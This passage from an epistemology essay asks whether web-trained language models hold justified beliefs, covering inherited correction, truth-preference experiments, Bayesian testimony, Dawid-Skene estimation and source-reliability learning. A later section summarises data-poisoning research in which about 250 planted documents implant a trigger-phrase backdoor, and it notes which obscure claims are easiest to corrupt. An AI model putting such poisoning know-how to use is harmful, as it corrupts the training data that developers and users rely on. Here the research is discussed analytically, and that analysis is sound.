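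Reynolds proposes describing a system by the sources of information and the checks that affect its answers, and fixing the description before seeing how well the system does. Suppose a medical system looks up published guidelines and usually answers correctly. If we describe it only as reliable on medical questions, we might trust it to judge a particular patient's condition. We would not expect its success to carry over to questions that need a measurement if we described it as a system that looks up guidelines. Reynolds accepts that the proposal fails if such descriptions don't improve predictions about new cases, and has so far tested this only on simulated data.

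### Inherited and live correction

The checks Reynolds has in mind include corrections people made before training, such as a repeated measurement of a melting point. Reynolds calls the benefit a model inherits from these corrections "derivative answerability" and contrasts it with "live answerability," in which a newly discovered mismatch with the facts can still affect the system's output.

Derivative answerability requires more than training on text that people revised. For a model to inherit correction in Reynolds's sense, people must have corrected the text against the facts, and the effects of those corrections must survive filtering and training. Propagandists also revise their work, but in response to their audience and their party. A model trained on propaganda inherits the effects of those revisions, which may have made the text more persuasive without making it more accurate. The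 seller of aluminium-free deodorant, for example, gets prompt feedback about which headlines attract customers, but none from cancer rates.

A system can correct new errors only if it receives information about the relevant facts and can register that its answer does not match them. The check must not repeat the original mistake, and it must show what is wrong precisely enough for the system to respond. The system must also be able to improve the answer in time. A thermometer with an independent monitor that raises accurate alerts would still lack this ability if everyone ignored the alerts.

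Inherited correction could justify beliefs about subjects on which many people have taken measurements, written and corrected errors over a long time, such as the melting point of salt. On Goldman's theory, a model does not need to be able to repeat the measurement, because justification depends on the history of the belief. Reynolds expects this inheritance to preserve general patterns better than particular records. A text-only model may therefore give a sound account of a well-studied subject but invent the authors and quotations in its references. Inherited correction also gives little support to beliefs about obscure sources, and it can't reveal errors that people discovered only after training ended.

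Live correction could justify a belief about a current figure or a patient's temperature, but only if the check covers that belief. If a user points out a mistake with good evidence, a chat model can correct it for the rest of the conversation. But its weights don't change, so without some stored memory the model starts the next conversation with the same mistake.

When a model trains against a program that checks proofs or runs code, the checker exposes new errors and the training process corrects them. After training ends, the model keeps only the effects of those corrections. A model that became good at arithmetic this way may reliably add up a company's accounts, but it can't tell whether the figures in them are right.

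### Whether prediction favours truth

A model benefits from the corrections in its corpus only if it learns them in training. The corpus usually contains the old error as well, so it matters whether training to predict text favors the true version. Krestnikov tested this in controlled experiments with contradictory mathematics, in which each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

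Krestnikov measured how the trained model divided its probability between the correct solution and every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

Each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average, but the corpus contained only one of them. A model that exactly copied the frequencies in the corpus would give the others no probability, so its share would be 50% however many wrong solutions the sum included.

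Researchers more often compare the correct solution with a single wrong one. This can make a model appear to favour the truth when it does not. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 50% of its probability and has not memorised which error was in its training data, so it gives 5% to each of ten wrong solutions. Compared with any one of them, the correct solution has $50/(50+5)$, or 91%, of the pair's combined probability, even though half of the model's total probability is on errors.

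This effect was large. With random errors, the model with 86 million weights had a share of 59.0%, 9 percentage points above the baseline. The correct solution got 77.6% when compared only with the wrong solution in the corpus, and it won 87.4% of one-to-one comparisons. These two measures overstate the advantage about threefold and fourfold, respectively. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two in a further test on the smallest model, wins in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at about 48%. Krestnikov had used that rise as the main evidence in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the argument.

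The three smaller models had shares of 19%, 32% and 44%. These shares don't show that the models preferred falsehoods, because very small models also put a lot of probability on wrong solutions that never occurred. On a second corpus, which Krestnikov built differently, the preference for correct solutions appeared in a model with 12 million weights and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the shares were between 43.5% and 48.8%. About half of the shortfall below 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. With a single false rule, there is only one possible wrong solution, so one-to-one comparisons can't exaggerate the result.

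The exception was a rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million weights and 62.6% in the smallest model. The false step conflicts with the correct working around it, which may matter, but Krestnikov did not test this. Complicating the rule by using up to 64 different amounts did not increase the share. This counts against the idea behind the paper's title, that models favour truth because it takes less information to store than error does.

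Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and tested them on new problems. The shares of the correct solution were:

| Kind of error | 86 million weights | 418 million to 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Error depends on a digit in the problem | not tested | 43.1–44.7% |
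| Fixed amount added to first multiplication | 55.6% | not tested |

The advantage over random errors did not grow with size within the larger group. When a digit in the problem determined the error, a model could learn to predict the wrong solution, and the correct solution's share fell below 50%. Even so, a model with 474 million weights gave the correct solution 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong solution that the digit selected. Much of the remaining probability was on other wrong solutions, so these models may have had lower confidence in the arithmetic rather than a stronger tendency to follow the false pattern.

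A reliabilist should care about both the correct answer's share of the probability and which answer the model would give. If errors split half of the probability among themselves, the correct answer can rank first even in a model with no preference for truth. The one-to-one comparisons exaggerate such a preference, but they correctly indicate that the truth often ranks above a particular error. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-weight models write out solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, and those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%.

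This advantage can persist when most of the text is wrong. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies would be correct 20% of the time, but the model with 86 million weights was correct 36.1% of the time. When the errors were consistent, the model preferred them more often as they became more common. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions followed a false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

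### How models track which text is true

In Krestnikov's experiments, nothing earlier in the text shows whether a solution will be correct, but the earlier text on a real page provides more evidence about what follows. According to the persona hypothesis, models learn to represent different kinds of writer, some more truthful than others, because knowing who is writing helps to predict the text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a simple version of this idea, in which true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones.

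Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events whose status was certain had not happened. If these were spread at random, both events would be ones that had not happened in about 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. This is only indirect evidence that falsehoods cluster, because an article that correctly reports that two meetings did not take place contains two such events but no false statement.

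To see how clustering could teach a model about truth, Ravfogel and colleagues imagine a corpus of short texts, each containing two facts. A text might name a country and its capital, then a person and their nationality. With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from $A$ possible answers. Suppose a model has memorized the correct answers and is about to predict the second answer in a text.

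If it ignores whether the first answer was correct, it should give the correct second answer the probability

$$\alpha = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{A},$$

because a random choice is occasionally right. Each of the $A-1$ wrong answers should get $\beta = (1-\rho)/A$. The average loss is then

$$L_{\text{ignore}} = -\alpha \ln \alpha - (A-1)\,\beta \ln \beta.$$

Now suppose the model can tell from the first answer which kind of text it is reading. In a true text it predicts the second answer with certainty, so its loss is zero. In a false text every answer is equally likely, so its loss is $\ln A$. The average is

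$$L_{\text{track}} = (1-\rho)\ln A.$$

When $A$ is very large, $\alpha$ is close to $\rho$, and the wrong answers contribute about $-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)\ln A$ to $L_{\text{ignore}}$. Subtracting $L_{\text{track}}$ removes the term in $\ln A$ and leaves

$$L_{\text{ignore}} - L_{\text{track}} \to -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

This quantity is the binary entropy of $\rho$, which measures how uncertain the model would otherwise be about whether a text is true or false. It is 0.69 when half of the texts are true and 0.06 when 99% are. Training therefore rewards the model for tracking truth, most strongly when true and false texts are equally common.

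Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on texts, 99% of which were true. The models learned in two stages. They memorized the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, a simple probe could distinguish true texts from false ones using the models' internal states, and the models became less confident of a memorized answer after a false text. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, was also less confident after false text. The probability it assigned to the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers pushed its internal state in the direction that distinguished true sentences from false ones, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise.

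These results show how prediction could lead a model to represent truth, but in the imagined corpus the "true" answer is defined as the one that occurs most often with a given subject. This answer can be the most common even when most texts are false, because random errors rarely coincide. With 512 possible answers and only 10% of texts true, the correct answer appears about 10% of the time and each wrong one about 0.2% of the time. If most writers made the same mistake, however, their answer would be the most common, and the model would learn to treat it as true.

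Tracking the kind of text also doesn't mean preferring the truth. If a model can tell from a page's opening which side the page will take, it lowers its loss by asserting the antiperspirant link on the pages that assert it. When a user asks about antiperspirants without giving such clues, the answer depends on which kind of writer the model imitates by default, and later training may influence this more than pretraining does.

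### Scattered and shared errors

A reliabilist can be fairly optimistic about claims that people get wrong in different ways. Pages that give the wrong melting point for salt probably give different wrong figures, so the correct figure is likely to be the most common even if many pages contain errors. The small extra preference that Krestnikov found would help a little. A model's beliefs about such claims could therefore be more reliable than a typical page, and justified on Goldman's theory, even if the model has no information about who wrote the pages.

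Training offers no such protection when people repeat the same mistake. In most of Krestnikov's tests, models did not favour correct solutions over a consistent false rule, and they followed the rule more often as it became more common. A rumour about trapped toxins is a repeated mistake of this kind, and someone can create one deliberately by flooding a corpus with matching pages. For such claims, the model's reliability depends mainly on how many of its sources are right. Tracking different kinds of writer might still help if the people who spread the rumour also make mistakes about settled matters, because the model could then associate the rumour with unreliable text. It will not help when otherwise careful writers share a false belief.

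This difference suggests a partial answer to the generality problem. A reliabilist could assess the reliability of learning from the web separately for claims on which mistakes tend to scatter and claims on which they tend to coincide. This classification does not depend on first deciding which beliefs are justified, and some experimental evidence suggests that it predicts what models learn. It is still incomplete, since models did favour the truth over one consistent false rule, and mathematical problems are much simpler than medicine. But it does separate the belief about salt from the belief about antiperspirants. Pretraining alone would not justify even a correct belief about antiperspirants unless the model's belief depended more on the pages that report the studies than on the number of pages on each side.

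## How much one report, or many that agree, should count

A page that reports a study deserves more weight than a page that repeats a rumour, and probability theory shows how to work out how much more. Let $H$ be a claim and $E$ the fact that a source has asserted it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true, given the report, is $P(E \mid H)P(H)/P(E)$, and the probability that it is false is $P(E \mid \neg H)P(\neg H)/P(E)$. Dividing one by the other removes $P(E)$:

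$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

A report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9. A source asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. The source is fairly good, but the claim is still probably false because its prior probability was so low.

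Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003) measures a source's reliability as one minus the inverse of this ratio, which gives 0.75 here. The measure is 0 for a source that answers at random and 1 for a source that never asserts a falsehood. A page that covers few subjects might assert the claim with probability 0.08 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. Its report would count just as much, but its failure to mention the claim would count for much less. If the first source did not mention the claim, the probability would fall from 10% to about 3%, while the same omission from the other page would leave it above 9%. Nearly every web page omits nearly every claim, so a model usually learns little from an omission.

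### Independent reports and copies

If three such sources assert the claim independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 64. The odds become 64 to 9, and the probability is about 88%. The multiplication is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, one report tells us nothing about whether another source will make it:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, H) = P(E_2 \mid H), \qquad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg H) = P(E_2 \mid \neg H)$$

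If two of the three pages copied the third, they would contain the same assertion whether or not it was true. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 31%.

Conditionally independent reports can still be evidence of one another. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that one witness's report normally leads us to expect the next witness to agree. In the example, the probability that a given source will assert the claim rises from 26% before any reports to 38% after one other source has asserted it. It rises only because the first report makes the claim more likely to be true.

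Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways sources can fail to be independent. In their detective story, one source says that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Their reports are weak evidence if the sources agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. Web pages can fail to be independent in the second way without any copying, because writers who start from the same mistaken idea may work out the same consequences.

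Much of the web lies somewhere between copying and independence. Suppose the second of two pages may have copied the first, and would otherwise have been an independent source of the same quality:

| Chance that the second page is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after both pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 64% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 32% |
| 100% | 1 | 31% |

A copy can count for more if the copier checked the original. If an editor reprints 90% of true reports and 30% of false ones, a reprint has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the report is true from 31% to 57%.

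A count of pages can be very misleading. Suppose 100 pages take a side on whether antiperspirants cause breast cancer, with 43 for and 57 against, about the proportions in the Dolma sample. If each page were independent and 80% likely to be right, the 14 extra pages against the link would multiply the odds against it by $4^{14}$, or about 270 million. But about 80 of 100 such pages should agree, and a split as even as 57 to 43 would almost never happen. So the pages must be much less reliable than that, or far from independent, or both.

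### Agreement among sources that are not credible alone

Even if a model finds no individual page on a subject credible, the agreement between pages may be evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes C. I. Lewis's classic 1946 discussion of rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may confirm the story only slightly, but "this agreement is highly unlikely" unless the witnesses are telling the truth, because a false witness could have told so many other stories.

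Suppose a crime has 100 equally likely suspects. Each witness has a 10% chance of having seen the culprit, and otherwise names a suspect at random. If one witness names someone, the probability that this person is guilty is only 11%. If two witnesses independently name the same person, the probability is 60%, and if three do, it is 95%.

With 1,000 suspects, each is less likely to be guilty at the start, but two matching accusations raise the probability that the accused is guilty to 93%, because accusations are much less likely to match by chance. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of *Bayesian Epistemology* by Bovens and Hartmann, discusses this surprising pattern, in which agreement on a less plausible report justifies more confidence than agreement on a more plausible one.

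Lewis thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that agreement among independent witnesses could be convincing even if they had none. In 1997, Michael Huemer proved that it could not, given conditional independence. The proof is short when we put it in terms of odds:

1. A witness has no credibility if the report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so that $P(H \mid E_1) = P(H)$.
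2. This is possible only if the report's likelihood ratio is 1.
3. If the reports are conditionally independent, their joint likelihood ratio is the product of the separate ones, $1 \times 1 = 1$.
4. So both reports together leave the probability where it was.

In the crime example, two witnesses who always guess will name the same one of 100 suspects only 1% of the time, and when they do, that suspect is the culprit only 1% of the time. Their agreement is surprising, but they are no more likely to agree on the culprit than on any other suspect. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who say different things that support each other, such as that a suspect owns a gun and that he is a professional criminal.

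Huemer later decided that his proof did not refute BonJour, because BonJour need not accept conditional independence. In *Weak bayesian coherentism*, Huemer (2007) derived a condition under which two sources without individual credibility can still raise a claim's probability together. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 paper, gives the condition as

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, H) > P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg H).$$

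Once one witness has asserted the claim, the other must be more likely to agree if it is true. The following invented probabilities meet this condition for a claim with a prior of 50%:

| What the witnesses do | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assert it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Only one asserts it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
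| Neither asserts it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |

Each witness asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, so one report is no evidence for it, but two reports raise its probability to 80%. The last row shows a difficulty Huemer noticed himself, which is that the claim gets just as much support when neither witness asserts it, a result no coherentist would want.

Huemer redefines a witness as lacking credibility when the claim's probability stays the same if that witness asserts it and the other does not. This removes the unwanted result but concedes something to Lewis. If two assertions raise the probability and one without the other leaves it unchanged, then hearing from one witness must raise it a little as long as we don't know what the other will say. By the original definition, that witness has some credibility. Huemer still doesn't find coherentism plausible. *Reconciling probability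 theory and coherentism* (2014) avoids the result differently, by showing that the proof does not apply to witnesses who also agree on incidental details.

None of these replies helps much with rumours on the web. Unlike the witnesses in the table, whose reports seldom agree when the claim is false, people who spread a false rumour agree even on its details, because they heard it from one another.

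Even with independent and partly reliable sources, we can't simply score a body of text for coherence and believe the version with the highest score. Bovens and Hartmann show this with the probability that a story of $n$ claims is wholly true, after one equally reliable source has reported each claim:

$$P^* = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \cdots + a_nx^n}$$

Here $a_i$ is the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the claims are false, and $x$ is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. Take two stories of three claims, each with a 10% prior chance of being wholly true. In the butler story, there is a 50% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 40% chance that all three are. In the gardener story, there is a 40% chance that exactly one is false and a 50% chance that exactly two are. If the sources have a likelihood ratio of 10, the gardener story is more probable after the reports, at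 69% compared with 66%. If the ratio is 2, the butler story is more probable, at 25% compared with 24%. Whichever story a measure of coherence ranks higher, there is some level of reliability at which the other is more probable. Olsson has proved a similar result in a different way.

Coherence could still be a useful but fallible sign of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that the more coherent of two sets of claims is usually more probable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert also found that, in a standard case, some measures of coherence indicate how reliable the sources are. If so, a model could use agreement to find out which sources to trust.

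### Estimating truth and reliability together

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene faced this kind of problem with medical records. Different people had recorded patients' answers to questions, the records disagreed, and nobody had the true answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their solution, which jointly estimates the true answers and each recorder's error rates. It assumes the records are conditionally independent given the truth. Researchers now use the method to combine labels from paid online workers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, treats the move from majority voting to such models as a milestone.

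A simplified version gives each source a single accuracy:

1. Start by assuming that every source has the same accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Use the accuracies to calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three local history sites, the Atlas, the Beacon and the Chronicle, answer 100 yes-or-no questions about old bridges. All three agree on 60 questions. The Chronicle disagrees with the other two on 30, the Beacon on 6 and the Atlas on 4. With every accuracy at 80%, an answer that all three sites give has a probability of 98%, and an answer that two of them give has a probability of 80%. The Chronicle is in the minority most often, so its accuracy falls, and its votes count for less in the next round:

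| Estimated accuracy | Atlas | Beacon | Chronicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After one round | 89% | 87% | 73% |
| After two rounds | 94% | 92% | 68% |
| In the end | 98% | 92% | 67% |

On four questions, the Atlas gives an answer that no other source gives. A majority vote would reject that answer, but under the final estimates it has a 66% probability of being correct.

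In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google applied the same idea to the web. They point out that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, because many gossip sites score highly on measures that count links. They estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages using 2.8 billion facts, such as a person's nationality or date of birth, that programs had extracted from web pages. When a page yielded too few facts to judge, they could pool it with other pages from the same site.

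They also had to separate a page's mistakes from those of the extraction programs, which earlier work had found to be far more common. In their example, four pages state that Barack Obama is American and two that he is Kenyan. Five programs of varying quality read these pages and two others that don't mention his nationality. Counting each program's reading of each page as a separate report gives 12 reports for each country. Their model estimates what each page states before it compares the pages, which restores the count of four to two.

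The model also takes into account how many ways there are to be wrong. If a page has accuracy $a$ and its errors fall equally on $n$ wrong answers, its likelihood ratio for its answer against any particular wrong one is

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/n} = \frac{na}{1-a}.$$

If a page is only 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, the ratio is 15. Four such pages against two then make it 99.5% probable that Obama is American. Agreement among mediocre sources is strong evidence here because, as Lewis said, independent errors seldom coincide. On a yes-or-no question, where $n$ is 1, the same page has a ratio of only 1.5.

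### Swapping true and false

The calculation about the bridges seems to find out which sites are reliable from nothing except what they say. In fact, step 1 assumes part of the answer. Two independent sites agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If we write $w = 2p - 1$ for a site with accuracy $p$, so that a site that guesses has $w = 0$, it follows that

$$2 \times (\text{rate of agreement}) - 1 = w_1 w_2.$$

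The Atlas agrees with the Beacon on 90 questions and with the Chronicle on 66, and the Beacon and the Chronicle agree on 64. The three products are therefore 0.8, 0.32 and 0.28, which gives

$$w_{\text{Atlas}}^2 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.32}{0.28} \approx 0.914, \qquad w_{\text{Atlas}} \approx \pm 0.956.$$

The positive root gives the Atlas an accuracy of 98%, and the negative root gives it 2%. Since the products are all positive, the roots for all three sites must have the same sign. Either all three sites do better than guessing, or the Atlas is right 2% of the time, the Beacon 8% and the Chronicle 33%, and the true answer to every question is the reverse of what we thought. Both solutions fit the data equally well. If we had started the sites at 20% instead of 80%, the same four steps would have led to the second solution.

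Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, write out the probability of the data under this model. Each answer contributes $(1+w)/2$ if it matches the truth and $(1-w)/2$ if it does not. Reversing every true answer turns matches into mismatches, and reversing the sign of every $w$ turns $(1-w)/2$ back into $(1+w)/2$, so the probability of the data is unchanged. Researchers usually exclude the reversed solution by assuming that accuracy is at least one half for every source, on average across the sources, or for one particular source. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody had worked out the conditions under which the data are enough to determine the answer when Dawid and Skene published their method. Later researchers proved that the data are enough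 in several special cases.

A few verified answers can replace the assumption. If someone visits one bridge and finds that the Atlas was right about it, this favours the ordinary solution over the reversed one by about 45 to 1. By default, Dong and colleagues assumed a starting accuracy of 80% for each page, but they also tried basing it on how well the page's facts matched Freebase, a public database.

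Reversal is less likely when a question has many possible answers, because the sources gather around one answer and we can assume it is true, provided that sources that are wrong give different wrong answers. If most sources share the same error, the method will treat that error as true and rate the sources that avoided it as less reliable.

Copying causes the same problem. Suppose we replace the Beacon with a site that copies everything in the Chronicle. The two always agree, and each agrees with the Atlas on 66 questions. The formula now puts the Chronicle's accuracy at 100%, up from 67%, and the Atlas's at 66%, down from 98%. A majority vote would do no better, because the Chronicle and its copy outnumber the Atlas. But *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) finds that majority voting generally performs better than Dawid and Skene's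 method when that method's assumptions are wrong.

### What the two sides of the testimony debate can claim

Reductionists can point to the swap as a precise version of their argument. However many documents a text-only model compares, agreement between sources on yes-or-no questions can't show which answers are true unless the model has something else to go on. Verified answers give it that, and they need not rest on testimony. The calculation also helps reductionists answer the objection that nobody could check enough reports. One visit to a bridge can be good evidence about three sites and all 100 of their answers, if each site is about equally accurate on every question. The visit would still be weak evidence about the sites' medical pages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several earlier Bayesian accounts of how hearers could get the reasons reductionists require.

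Non-reductionists can reply that the method still works without verified answers if we presume that sources are on the whole better than guessing. This presumption is a form of default trust that evidence can defeat for individual sources, as it partly did for the Chronicle. It is much weaker than a right to believe what one reads. The source in the first example did much better than guessing, yet after its report the probability of the claim was still only 31%. It entitles a model to treat a report as some evidence, but whether the model should believe the report depends on how probable the claim was before and what other sources say.

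Reductionists and non-reductionists both need reports to be conditionally independent, and neither view's principle establishes that they are. A reductionist who has verified that one site is accurate still has to find out whether the next site copied it, and so does a non-reductionist who presumes that both sites are honest.

### Copied, machine-written and planted pages

Dong and colleagues treated web sources as independent and noted that nobody had found a way to detect copying among billions of them. Deduplicating a training corpus doesn't make its sources independent, because it leaves retellings in place.

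A language model can retell a claim any number of times. A thousand articles by one model on whether antiperspirants are safe may differ in wording, but they all depend on the same training, so if the model is wrong about the question, most of them will probably be wrong. Huemer remarks that a witness gains no extra credibility by repeating a claim, and the thousand articles are close to that kind of repetition. If the model learned the claim from web pages, its articles also add little to the evidence those pages already provide.

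Someone may also have planted pages on purpose. A simple bound shows how much this possibility should limit a reader's confidence. Let $f$ be the probability that someone has flooded the web with pages asserting a claim, regardless of whether it is true. If the claim is false, the reader will still find a mass of agreeing pages with probability at least $f$. If it is true, the probability of finding them is at most 1. So

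$$\frac{P(\text{mass of agreeing pages} \mid H)}{P(\text{mass of agreeing pages} \mid \neg H)} \le \frac{1}{f}.$$

If there is a 5% chance of such a campaign, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, and a claim that starts at 10% can't rise above 69% however many pages assert it. Ten thousand pages are hardly better evidence than the first few. The same limit applies to an honest rumour if $f$ is the probability that it would have spread even if it were false. To justify more confidence, the reader needs evidence that a common origin is unlikely, such as agreement from people who used different methods or who would have preferred the opposite conclusion. An example of the latter would be a deodorant company's admission that ordinary antiperspirants are safe.

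Planting pages in a corpus appears to be practical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that found it feasible to manipulate the web text developers collect. They asked how many documents an attacker would need. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would protect large models because they train on so much text that even a small percentage is many documents.

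Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents in the training text to make the models write nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred planted documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In a separate test of a different triggered behaviour, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

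The experiment tested a triggered behaviour, and we can't assume that 250 pages would also implant a false belief. The planted documents had no competition, because nothing else in the corpus told the models what to do when they met the phrase. In Krestnikov's experiments, where true and false answers did compete, the proportion of each made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact, though in a later stage of training, with far less other text. The 250-page result therefore seems most worrying for claims that the rest of the corpus hardly mentions, such as the history of a small town or the record of a little-known company. A few hundred planted pages could be almost everything a model has to learn from on such a subject, and a larger corpus would protect it only if it contained more honest pages on the same subject.

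Antiperspirants are a different case because the corpus contains plenty of text on both sides. The strength of the evidence depends on how many separate origins the pages have. Many of the pages that assert the link repeat one story about trapped toxins, and many that deny it probably rely on the same few studies, so the count of pages exaggerates the evidence on both sides. Suppose the story was about equally likely to spread whether or not it was true, a likelihood ratio of 1, and the studies were five times as likely to find no link if none exists as if one does. A 10% prior probability of a link then falls to about 2%, whether the pages split 43 to 57 or 90 to 10. To calculate this, a model would have to know which pages share an origin, and few web pages record where their claims came from.

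## Whether models weigh sources by reliability

Suppose every web page did record where its claims came from, so that a model could see that one page on antiperspirants came from the American Cancer Society and another from a seller of aluminium-free deodorant. This would help only if the model gave the two pages different weight. Researchers have tested three abilities that this might involve:

- Knowing: the model rates the Society as more reliable when someone asks.
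- Reading: with both pages in its prompt, the model follows the Society's.
- Learning: training on the Society's page changes the model's beliefs more than training on the seller's page does.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Most studies concern reading, but only learning directly affects the beliefs a model takes from its corpus.

### Learning from tagged sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can teach a model which sources to learn from. They further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases such as "xyz". Some of the training text was questions with answers, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). The rest was definitions that linked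 an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with a tag that stood for its source. The tags were random strings of characters, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand.

The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on questions and definitions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, which made that source reliable. Definitions with the other tag never did. One might define an alias as Socrates, for example, when the answers described someone who had lived in Britain.
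2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and on no questions.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model did better on those that the reliable source had defined, even though this time the definitions were correct under both tags. A model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both. The difference must have come from the first stage, because the tags were arbitrary and changed from one run to the next. The model had also learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so it was treating the reliable source's definitions as true more often without remembering them better.

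The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was wider when the researchers directly asked for the name behind an alias. It first became noticeable in a model with a billion weights and grew with model size. That growth may come from larger models' greater general knowledge rather than better judgment of sources, because the test relies on facts such as that Socrates never lived in Britain.

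The strength of the preference depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When definitions with a given tag were right only half the time, the model ignored the tag. When 95% of the reliable source's definitions were true and 95% of the unreliable source's were false, the model relied on the tag more than on the answers. It learned the reliable source's few false definitions better than the unreliable source's few true ones.

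In the second stage, the researchers gave some definitions a tag the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from this unknown source than on those from the reliable one, a result the researchers can't explain. If the model had only learned to distrust the unreliable source, it should have done about equally well on the unknown and reliable sources. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better on the reliable source than on the unknown one, as they had expected. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can teach a model to discount an unreliable source than that it can teach extra trust in a reliable one.

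Krasheninnikov and colleagues say their work is the first to show unambiguously that ordinary training can have this effect. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also credits a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues with showing that models absorb more from reliable sources.

### Gradient alignment

A possible explanation concerns how training on one document affects a model's answers about another. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_d$. If $g_q$ is the gradient for a question about the same alias, the step changes the loss on the question by approximately

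$$-\eta \, g_q \cdot g_d.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer, but if they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition with almost no effect on its answers.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients more for the reliable source's definitions than for the unreliable source's. They measured the angles for the new aliases before the model had trained on them, and found the gradients better aligned for the reliable tag. The distance between the gradients did not show this, perhaps because the reliable source's gradients were also larger.

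Earlier research had found that training on small batches of text favours aligned gradients. The preference for the reliable source weakened as the batches got larger, and it almost disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on everything else then, so this result is weak evidence about the cause.

If the explanation is right, training could respond to a source without the model ever considering whether to believe it. This would be a limited form of the alertness that some non-reductionists require. The researchers also found the effect in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image classifier, so it does not depend on knowledge from pretraining. They have not shown that it occurs with the kind of text that large models train on.

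### Credible names in realistic documents

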